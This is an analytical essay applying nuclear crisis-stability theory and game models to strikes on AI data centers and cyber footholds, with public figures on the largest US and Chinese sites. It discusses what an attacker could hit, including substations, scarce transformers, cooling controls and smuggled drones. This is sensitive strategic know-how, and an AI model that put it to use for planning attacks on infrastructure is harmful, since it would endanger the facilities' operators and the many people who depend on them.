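# Crisis Stability and First-Strike Incentives Created by AI Data Centers and Cyber Weapons

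## What crisis stability and preemption mean

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. American strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, and scholars later applied it to conventional war. The same problem now arises with the large data centers where companies and governments build and run artificial intelligence, and with the software tools that states use to break into one another's networks. A government might have a reason to move early because a large data center is expensive and hard to hide, or because a tool for breaking in may stop working once the victim discovers it.

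Suppose China has declared a quarantine of Taiwan and American warships are on their way, but nobody has fired yet. Over the preceding years, each side's hackers have gained hidden access to the other's ports, power companies and military supply systems. Each side also relies on AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips that build and run AI models, and some of each side's clusters are within range of the other's missiles.

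If Washington struck first, it could use its footholds in Chinese networks to disrupt the loading of ships before Chinese defenders found and closed them. It could also hit the clusters that sort satellite and drone images for the Chinese navy, leaving China less able to track American forces in the first week of fighting. Beijing could do the same to the United States, and each government knows that the other is making this calculation. A first strike could also serve a longer-term aim. If an American cluster is building a model that Beijing expects to be decisive in two years, Beijing could use the crisis as an occasion to destroy it. But striking first carries risks for either side. A missile strike on a data center may start a war that both could have avoided, a foothold can usually be used only once, and a copy of the model may survive elsewhere.

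### Striking first and striking second

First-strike advantage is how much better a state fares by striking first than by being struck first. Even a large advantage need not start a war, because in most crises peace is better than either. To strike first, a leader must also think war is likely. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) sets out the standard reasoning before testing it. If war looks likely enough and going first helps, a first strike can seem "the least of evils", even to a state that expects terrible retaliation.

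Officials speak of "strategic stability" more often than crisis stability, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) complained that governments tend not to define the term. Japan's defense research institute, NIDS, gives it two conditions: neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis, and neither has an incentive to expand its nuclear arms. Crisis stability is the first condition. American and Soviet experts generally understood it as "first strike stability" between nuclear forces, according to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. Applying the idea to data centers and networks broadens it, because the first strike may use a conventional missile or malicious code, and its target may never have been able to retaliate.

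Studies of bombers parked in the open led Cold War planners to prefer weapons that could survive an attack. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) estimated the damage that Soviet intercontinental missiles, which did not yet exist, could do to the American bomber fleet. Radar near the bases would give three minutes' warning at best. Three or four missiles would be enough for each of the most distant bases, and about 150 in all could destroy over 80 percent of the bombers. An American president with such a fleet could count on hurting the Soviet Union only by striking first. Soviet leaders would know this, so they would also have a reason to strike first. Wohlstetter and Hoffman called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation" and thought that both sides would become "trigger happy".

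Their remedy was to shelter the bombers underground. A moderately strong shelter cut the expected damage from one bomb by a factor of about seven, and the toughest design, with the aircraft split into two groups, cut it by a factor of about 200. If most of the bombers would survive an attack, the attacker gains little, and the defender can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Strategists call the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate second-strike capability.

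Four years later, Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, objected that Washington was answering Soviet rockets with more rockets when it should have been calculating what would survive an attack. A journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten were in very strong shelters at ten separate places, the odds of any given one surviving were about one in a million. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could eliminate it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Bases close to the Soviet border were more exposed because the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times the explosive yield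 there that they could send across an ocean, and the US Air Force had already decided to bring many of its bombers home.

A submarine at sea escapes most of this because an attacker cannot locate it. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for any retaliatory force: it has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its target. Submarines are very good at surviving an attack but bad at receiving the order, since an enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy command centers. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a cyber intruder could also, at least in principle, cut nuclear forces off from the leaders who command them. A state that feared this might feel pressure to act quickly even if all its submarines were safe.

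*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the type of forces a state has and the way it bases them affect stability more than their total number, so cuts alone could even reduce stability. Parked bombers gave an adversary a reason to strike first because they were easy to destroy and a serious threat if left alone. A large data center may well be easy to destroy too, but whether it poses a serious threat in a given week depends on the work it is doing.

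### AI clusters, exploits and footholds

An AI cluster is a group of chips, in one data center or several, wired together so closely that they can work on a single task. It needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. In training, the cluster builds a model by processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, write code or find ships in a satellite photograph.

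In a crisis, training and inference differ mainly in how soon an attack on them matters. An attack on a training run deprives the rival of a capability it would have had later. Inference supports current operations, so a navy that depends on it would notice the loss within minutes unless another cluster took over the load. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. If the owner has copied that file to another site, the model survives even if an attacker destroys the building, though the owner still needs chips somewhere to run it.

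An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain entry or control. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Pre-positioned access is a hidden foothold in a rival's network, kept for possible later use. The intruder may stay there for years without doing any damage. States also combine such tools with force. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Strategists call attacks with missiles, drones, bombs or saboteurs kinetic, to distinguish them from attacks by code.

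The phrase "use them or lose them" also comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes a government whose missiles an enemy could destroy on the ground. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a weapon early because it may soon be destroyed, discovered or made useless by a patch. The danger to a missile comes from an enemy attack, but a foothold in a network can be lost when a technician who doesn't know it exists installs a routine update.

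### Preemptive and preventive attack

Scholars use "preemptive" more narrowly than it is used in everyday speech, where it covers almost any attack described as defensive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other side to be much stronger later. *Striking First*, a study by the American defense research organization RAND, explains that a preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that wages preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, as Arab armies gathered, is the standard example of preemption. Germany had a strong preventive motive in 1914 because its leaders believed that an industrializing Russia would soon be too powerful to defeat.

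Preemption and prevention require different knowledge. A government considering preemption looks at forces that already exist and has to guess whether the enemy means to use them, because preparations for an attack can look much like precautions. A government considering prevention has to forecast what the rival will be able to do years from now, and it tends to judge the rival's intentions from general beliefs about its regime or ambitions. The preemptive motive weakens when the expected attack is further in the future, because the state can wait and preempt later, but the preventive motive can be strong even when no attack is in sight.

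Governments have a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive, because international law treats a truly preemptive attack as acceptable self-defense but usually doesn't treat a preventive one that way. The US and British governments called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, while RAND classes it as preventive. The US Defense Department's definition of preemption requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. RAND found this definition too narrow for analysis, since a state may sincerely act to forestall an attack that it thinks is only probable.

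Some cases have features of both preemption and prevention. Before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, its leaders feared a bomb that was still years off, but they also believed they would soon lose their chance to stop it. AI could produce the same combination. If Beijing feared what an American model would make possible in two years, and expected the developers to finish training it next week and copy the weights to a dozen sites, it would have little time to stop a long-term threat. A rushed attack would look like preemption from outside, even though the motive was preventive.

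RAND treats strikes made to stop the enemy's next move during a war as a separate case. Armies make such strikes constantly, as when American and allied aircraft attacked Iraqi communications in 2003 to keep missile launch orders from getting through. A strike on a data center in the middle of a war may be of this kind, and it is weak evidence that anyone would start a war that way.

### Escalation by choice, by misjudgment and by accident

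A crisis can become a war without either side deciding to strike first. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a later RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The threshold depends on the participants' perceptions, so one side may cross it without realizing it. In 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against a Bosnian Serb air-defense site because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

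In deliberate escalation, a government knows that an act will raise the stakes and does it anyway. Escalation is inadvertent when a government does something without expecting the other side to see it as escalatory. As UN forces drove north in Korea in 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war. China's warnings had been too subtle, and China did not realize that Washington had missed them. Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in charge intended. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

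The remedies differ as well. Threats can deter a deliberate act but not an inadvertent one, because the person committing it does not know he is doing anything the threat covers. He needs information about how the other side will see the act. Preventing accidents requires better equipment, training and orders.

Data centers and networks create many opportunities for unintended escalation. Code can spread beyond the network it was written for. A data center can also serve both commercial customers and an air force. This is an example of entanglement, in which one system serves two purposes and an attack on one also threatens the other. Trinkunas and Lin warn that an attack on satellites or communications networks that support both conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear attack, even if it was aimed at the conventional forces.

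### Two fears, and the evidence on them

A state might strike a rival's AI clusters or networks because it expects to be struck within days, which is preemption, or because it fears what the rival's AI will become, which is prevention. It could have either motive without the other. The example of the parked bombers mainly concerns preemption, which depends on warning time, what an attack would destroy and what the victim could still do afterwards. Prevention depends on forecasts. The fear behind it is strongest where people expect AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), and think that whoever gets there first will keep the lead. One proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

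The evidence varies in quality. Formal models, including one the economist Thomas Schelling devised for the nuclear standoff, can show when an incentive to strike would exist, but not whether leaders would act on it. Engineering facts about data centers and intrusions determine what an attacker could destroy and how quickly the victim could recover. The history of preemptive wars and of raids on nuclear programs records actual government decisions, but the cases are few and involve other technologies. Records of cyber conflict are more plentiful but omit whatever stayed secret. In wargames and surveys, officials and experts can respond to the exact crisis in question, but they know that no lives depend on their answers. Since 2026, data centers have also been attacked in wars.

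## What formal models say about striking first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) begins with a burglary. A homeowner takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects him to shoot, and so on. Either man could fire in self-defense at someone who only wanted to defend himself. Two business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem, since each may take it only because he suspects the other will.

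### Whether fear can feed on itself

Schelling first tried modeling the fear of surprise attack as an endless series of probabilities: the chance that the rival wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to attack, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to attack. He gave this up because each probability had to be guessed independently of the others. Instead he gave each side a single probability of attacking without good reason, whether through madness, a mistake or a secret preference for war. Both sides know both probabilities. Each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from attacking a rival that waits, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if it waits while the rival attacks.

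If each side's chance of a senseless attack is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If each side's chance is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack and end up with 0. Schelling also tried unequal chances, 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other. The erratic side would otherwise prefer to wait, but the steadier side now does better by attacking. The erratic side can predict this, so it attacks too.

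With these payoffs the tipping point is 0.5. Below it, further layers of suspicion don't make an attack more likely, because each side can see that the other doesn't have enough reason to attack. Above it, both sides are certain to attack. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the two sides move in turn. He had set out to find a spiral in which fear gradually raises the odds of war, but he did not find one for two calculating players with full information.

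The spiral returns if people act out of nervousness. A frightened burglar is more likely to shoot, and the homeowner sees this and becomes more frightened, which frightens the burglar further. Even calm governments can fall into the spiral if they depend on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and an operator who demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer bombers but respond to more seagulls. A government that fears attack will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival more to fear, so the rival does the same. Depending on the numbers, this process may level off or keep escalating. If it levels off, both sides are worse off than if both had been slower to react.

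An agreement to react more slowly would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how long the other will wait to be sure it is under attack. Schelling thought a government might do better to pay for improvements in its rival's warning system, or to visibly give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

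### The threshold for a preemptive strike

A more general rule uses the values that one government assigns to four outcomes. P is the value of peace, F the value of striking a rival that would not have struck, B the value of both sides striking, and S the value of waiting while the rival strikes. Let q be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival will strike.

Waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS, and striking is worth (1 − q)F + qB. Striking is better when q(B − S) is larger than (1 − q)(P − F). Solving for q gives the threshold:

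q > (P − F) / ((P − F) + (B − S))

P − F is the loss from attacking by mistake, and B − S is the loss from waiting by mistake. Schelling stated the same rule as odds, and his payoffs put the threshold at 0.5, as above. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used a simpler version in which a first strike has the same value whether or not the rival was about to attack. He called the threshold the "critical risk".

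The four cases below are illustrations with invented numbers.

| Case | P | F | B | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No important exposed asset | 0 | −40 | −50 | −60 | 0.80 |
| Exposed cluster that a first strike protects | 0 | −40 | −50 | −100 | 0.44 |
| Exposed cluster that a first strike does not protect | 0 | −40 | −90 | −100 | 0.80 |
| First case, but a first strike wins something large | 0 | −20 | −50 | −60 | 0.67 |

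In the first case, a government does better by striking first only if it is at least 80 percent sure that it will be attacked. If its navy comes to depend on one large AI cluster within range of enemy missiles, the loss from waiting too long rises from 60 to 100. The threshold then falls to 44 percent if striking first would destroy those missiles, and the government might attack even though it thinks peace is more likely.

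In the third case, the government's cluster is just as exposed, but the rival would have enough missiles left after a first strike to destroy it anyway. Striking first saves little, so the threshold goes back to 80 percent. In the fourth case, none of the government's own assets are at stake. The threshold falls because attacking a rival that was not going to strike does the government less net harm. The attack might, for example, destroy the only cluster the rival's air force can use, which would offset some of the harm.

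An exposed asset therefore creates preemptive pressure only if striking first protects it or wins something large. Parked bombers met the first condition, since a government that destroyed the enemy's bombers also protected its own. Destroying a rival's AI cluster does much less to protect a government's own cluster, because the rival still has its missiles. It may help if the rival needs its cluster to find targets for those missiles.

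Ellsberg's main example shows how one side's weapons can change the other side's threshold for attacking. The United States was considering unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet bombers and missiles could destroy them without warning, so they would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. But they would do great damage if America struck first, so Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting and would need less evidence of an American attack before launching their own. Soviet leaders would also see that Washington had more to gain from going first. Ellsberg preferred submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles, which could survive an attack without adding much to an American first strike. An AI cluster would resemble the missiles in Europe if it greatly improved its owner's first strike but could not survive the enemy's.

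### Backing down as an alternative

The threshold is based only on the choice between striking and waiting, but a government in a crisis can also back down. Powell examined games in which each side has an advantage in striking first but neither ever does. He identified four general conditions that together ensure that neither side strikes, and concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

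Suppose that Washington and Beijing would each rather concede the dispute than start a nuclear exchange, even by striking first. Whichever government has the last chance to act will concede, since an attack would bring terrible retaliation. The other government can foresee this, so it has no attack to forestall and no reason to strike at the step before. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, back to the start of the crisis. Each government would still rather strike first than second, but because both can back down, neither expects to face that choice.

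*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) extended the result to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, the crisis is completely stable if the perceived probability of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four. Adding a power with its own nuclear forces therefore makes this condition harder to meet.

The argument is less reassuring when conceding looks worse than fighting, or when a war could start by accident. It may also apply less well to data centers than to nuclear forces. States in Powell's model hold back because even a successful first strike would leave them open to terrible retaliation. But a government that expected only a conventional response to a missile strike on a data center might prefer the strike to a humiliating retreat.

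First-strike pressure can also make governments more careful about entering a crisis. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models two nuclear states whose incentive to strike first depends on the other's ability to retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. When one state had an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, the probability of conventional war fell dramatically. Exposed AI clusters could have a similar effect, but only if governments feared losing them nearly as much as they fear a nuclear strike. Otherwise, the clusters could make a crisis more dangerous without making governments less willing to enter one.

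### Prevention and promises that a stronger state would break

Ellsberg noted that peace can come to look worse, for example after defeat in a limited war or an uprising at home. In the first case in the table, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67 if the value of peace drops from 0 to −20. If it drops to −40, the threshold is zero, and the government need not expect an attack to strike first; its motive would then be preventive.

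But a bleak future does not explain why the two sides fail to make a deal, since war destroys things they both value. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. On his account, rational governments miss it for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, as a government might exaggerate how good its newest AI model is. Or they may be unable to make promises the other side can believe.

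Fearon traced preventive war to the second problem. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is strong it will have a reason to break the promise, and no authority exists to enforce it. The declining state knows this. Large concessions today might persuade it not to attack, but the rising state may not have enough to offer.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose two states dispute something worth T until the balance of power shifts and L afterwards. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later, and war costs it c. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get is all of T today and a share p₂ of L later, since later settlements will follow the new balance of power. It does better by fighting now if

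(p₁ − p₂)L > c + (1 − p₁)T

The left side is what the declining state loses from the shift. The right side is the cost of war plus the most the rising state can offer today beyond what the declining state would expect to win by fighting.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that T is 10, L is 90 and c is 15. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 70 percent to 30 percent, the left side is 36 and the right side is 18, so the state prefers war. If the chance will fall only to 60 percent, the left side is 9 and the state prefers peace, because the decline is too small to justify a war.

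This assumes that a war would stop the shift. An attack on a data center may not, because a copy of the model weights may survive or the rival may rebuild. If the attack stops the shift with probability s, the left side becomes s(p₁ − p₂)L. With the larger decline in the example, the attack is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of stopping the shift. The case for a strike would be weaker if it only delayed a rival's model by a few months, even if the attacker were right about how dangerous the finished model would be.

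Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. His argument applies to AGI, which many people think of as a prize that only one country can win. Two governments that cannot share a lead in AI could still agree that the leader will give the other access to its models, or guarantees about their military use. But the leader might not honor the agreement once it no longer had to.

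*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on how large the shift would be. In one of them, Fearon argues that AGI would not end each great power's vulnerability to the other's nuclear weapons. A first strike that had to find and destroy every weapon would be too complex, nobody could test it under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements or other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with a great economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, p₂ falls much less than the boldest forecasts imply, and the case for preventive war is correspondingly weak.

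Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that governments act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the means for a disarming strike could still attack. The inequality also depends on beliefs, since p₂ is an estimate by the declining state's leaders. Fearon's argument can therefore reduce the danger only if the leaders of both governments know and accept it.

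### Game models of the AGI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as misuse or loss of control. The countries have equal chances of winning if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one-half.

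The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than the shared cost, c. If it is, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is larger, both countries can hold back and neither has a reason to accelerate alone, but they may also both accelerate because each expects the other to. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 24, so both countries race if c is 10 and could agree to hold back if c is 30.

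In a second version, the countries choose in repeated rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and progress short of AGI also brings returns. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems closer. With the same numbers, a shared cost of 10 and a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, mutual restraint is stable if a round of shared caution returns about 1.6 more than accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 percent, the difference has to exceed 14.

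Neither country can attack the other in this model. The model includes war only through c, because Abraham and colleagues list great-power instability among the dangers of accelerating. Their result therefore concerns the pressure to build faster, not whether a country that is falling behind would bomb the leader. They also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way, which removes the disagreement about p₂ that could lead one side to attack.

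*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, models a game between the United States and China in which attack is one of the moves. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in the first version, which is played once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Later versions add repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

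Root set the game up as a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of that game both players always choose the hostile move. His first result follows from that setup and should not be read as a forecast of sabotage. Whether it applies to real rivals depends on whether the payoffs are right. If sabotage brought heavy retaliation, or delayed the rival by only a few weeks, the game might not be a prisoner's dilemma. The strikes that Root calls preemptive could also be preventive under the stricter definitions of those terms.

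### What the models cannot show

A government that put the chance of attack at 50 percent would strike in the second case in the table and wait in the third. The two cases differ only in whether striking first would save the cluster, which depends on details such as how many enemy missiles would survive. In a crisis, leaders would have to guess at both this and the chance of attack. A model can show which guesses matter most but cannot supply them. Ellsberg called his own framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers.

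The games described here also leave out features of the weapons, such as the possibility that an exploit may soon stop working, which Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev address in a separate model of timing. Games also cannot establish how often leaders reason in this way. Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that thresholds are usually high or that other considerations intervene.

Most of the models treat a government as one person with one set of values. Schelling knew this was a simplification and pointed out that if officials with different fears vote on whether to attack, the chance of a majority for war can rise gradually with the danger. This brings back the spiral that his two calculating players had avoided. Elsewhere in the book he doubted that any government has a firm plan for every important contingency, since nobody can fully predict which interests will prevail when the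 officials meet.

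## How AI data centers differ from other military targets

In the models above, the case for a first strike depends on what the strike would destroy or protect and how quickly the victim could recover. Much of this information is public for AI clusters, because satellites photograph the sites and many local governments publish building permits.

### The largest sites and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research group, compiles its *Data centers* directory from satellite images, permits and company statements. The directory covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. That total is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five largest sites, all in the United States, and gives their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

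| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft |

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The order also changes quickly. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first in November, with Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta have together today.

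The five sites have 28 percent of the power capacity in the directory. The directory covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If computing capacity is roughly proportional to power capacity, the five sites have about an eighth of the world total. Ownership is far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A single developer can also depend heavily on a few sites. For example, Anthropic uses New Carlisle and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor.

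Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's better-documented sites, has 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is so opaque. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's total, and nobody publishes where they are.

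If China planned an attack on American AI data centers, it could find the main sites on a public map but would have to attack the American homeland to hit them. The United States would know of fewer and smaller Chinese targets, and would be less confident that they were the important ones.

### Power, cooling and the time to rebuild

A large AI data center is hard to disguise because it has rows of cooling units on the roof or around the building, a line of diesel generators and a substation nearby. Epoch's analysts found Amazon buildings in Mississippi by looking for newly cleared land in a county the press had mentioned and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Some designs make capacity harder to estimate from overhead photographs. The New Carlisle data center's size and location are plain, but it cools its chips with outside air and has no obvious external cooling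 equipment.

An attacker could disrupt an AI data center without hitting the chips. Cutting the grid connection or destroying the substation would force the site onto its own generators. Data centers have traditionally had enough generators to run at full load, but Epoch finds that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly well below peak demand. Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which make it less dependent on the grid but give an attacker a second target. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory include electricity and water among the resources a rival could degrade, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A cyberattack on the cooling controls could also be harder to attribute than a missile strike.

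Replacing a large transformer can take longer than replacing a building. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says in one place that delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, and in another that they exceed two years. Only two American plants can make the large units that the most important military data centers would need, and China makes over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel.

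Construction records give a rough idea of how long rebuilding would take. Colossus 2 went from the first land clearing to its first working cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia processors, in less than eight months (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). The first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle took 22 months from visible foundations to operation (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, 2026). At Huawei's site, buildings have averaged about two years from the start of the shell.

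If the shell and the power supply survived, recovery could be much faster, because Epoch allows about three months to fill a completed Huawei building with servers. Replacing the servers would still be expensive, since computing and network equipment accounts for about $26 billion of the roughly $38 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of capacity. All these times come from peacetime, and war could shorten or lengthen them. A government might waive permits and give a destroyed site priority, or every other damaged site might need the same chips and transformers.

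Little is public about air defenses at AI data centers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends physical defenses like those of strategic ports and air bases, which suggests that the sites lack them now. For large countries, the main protection is location. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that placing data centers inside the United States or China protects them "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A Chinese missile fired at Texas would be an attack on the American homeland, and the US government might not know before impact whether the warhead was nuclear.

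Distance gives less protection against saboteurs. In 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb hit Russian bombers at their bases with drones that agents had smuggled deep into Russia. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, thought data centers could be attacked the same way.

### A comparison with older targets

| | Missile silo | Airfield | Power station | Uranium enrichment plant | AI cluster |
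|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Site visible; may or may not hold a missile | High | High | High on the surface, low if underground | High for large sites, lower for small ones |
| **Hardness** | Very high | Low for runways and parked aircraft, higher for shelters | Low | Low on the surface, very high if deep underground | Low |
| **Time to rebuild** | Years | Hours or days for a runway, years for aircraft | Months to years | Months to years | About eight months to two years in peacetime |
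| **Can it retaliate?** | Yes | Yes, through its aircraft | No | No | Not by itself, but it can guide weapons or run cyberattacks |
| **Can its product be copied elsewhere?** | No | No | No, but other stations can supply power | No, but the owner can move the uranium | Yes, the model weights |
| **Owner** | Government | Government, sometimes with a civil operator | Company or government | Usually government, sometimes a company | Mostly private companies |
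| **Who else depends on it?** | No civilian users | Airlines, if shared | Homes, hospitals, industry | Reactor operators, if civilian | Businesses, public agencies, other AI companies |

An AI cluster is as vulnerable to attack as the parked bombers of the 1950s, but it carries no weapons. A training cluster most resembles a uranium enrichment plant, since both make something that may be dangerous later. But unlike enriched uranium, which the owner would have to produce again after a strike, a model's weights can be copied and stored elsewhere. An owner who has done this loses only the ability to run the model at the bombed site.

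### Training, inference and a coming breakthrough

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure hardly applies to a training cluster. A government that fears losing its missiles in an attack can launch them first, but it cannot launch an unfinished training run. It could use an unfinished version of the model, but that would not require attacking anyone. Developers also save the state of a run at intervals, so if a saved copy exists elsewhere, an attack on the cluster would lose them the work since the last save and the use of the chips.

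The owner might still want to destroy the enemy's missiles before they could hit the cluster. The possible loss of the cluster would raise B − S, the loss from waiting by mistake. But that loss would have to be very large to justify a war, because the finished model would not have helped for weeks or months anyway.

Inference clusters can affect a crisis as it happens because they support current operations. The US military's main cloud program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, runs on the commercial systems of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An inference cluster running software agents that break into enemy networks would also be a weapon. This is the AI cluster most like a parked bomber, because its target would have a reason to destroy it early.

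Inference, however, is also the easiest work to move. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together, while a finished model can answer a query on one server or a few. The military can therefore spread inference over many sites and shift it when one fails. The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits this approach with helping Ukraine, which moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems after Russian missiles hit its command infrastructure. Destroying one building would achieve little if the other sites had the spare capacity to take over its work. The danger is greater where secret work can run only in a few approved facilities, or where a navy has no plan for operating without the system.

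A cluster close to a breakthrough may have no role in the current crisis, so a rival's motive for striking it would be preventive. The attack would have to stop or greatly delay the breakthrough, which would probably be difficult in the United States because the five largest sites have five different chip owners. Destroying Colossus 2 could badly hurt SpaceXAI and Anthropic while OpenAI, Google and Meta carried on. A serious attempt to halt American progress would mean hitting many sites in several states, which would be a major war rather than a quick raid. A strike might cause a longer delay in a country whose best chips are in one or two places.

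An attack is also less likely to succeed once the owner has copied the finished weights. A government considering a preventive attack would therefore feel the most pressure near the end of a training run, if it could tell when that was, but rivals have great difficulty observing each other's AI progress.

### Copied weights and spare capacity

Copying the weights is technically easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. Sending that over a link of two to five gigabits per second would take between half an hour and a little over an hour. A developer who wants to resume training also needs other data from the run, which can be several times larger than the weights but would still take hours to send.

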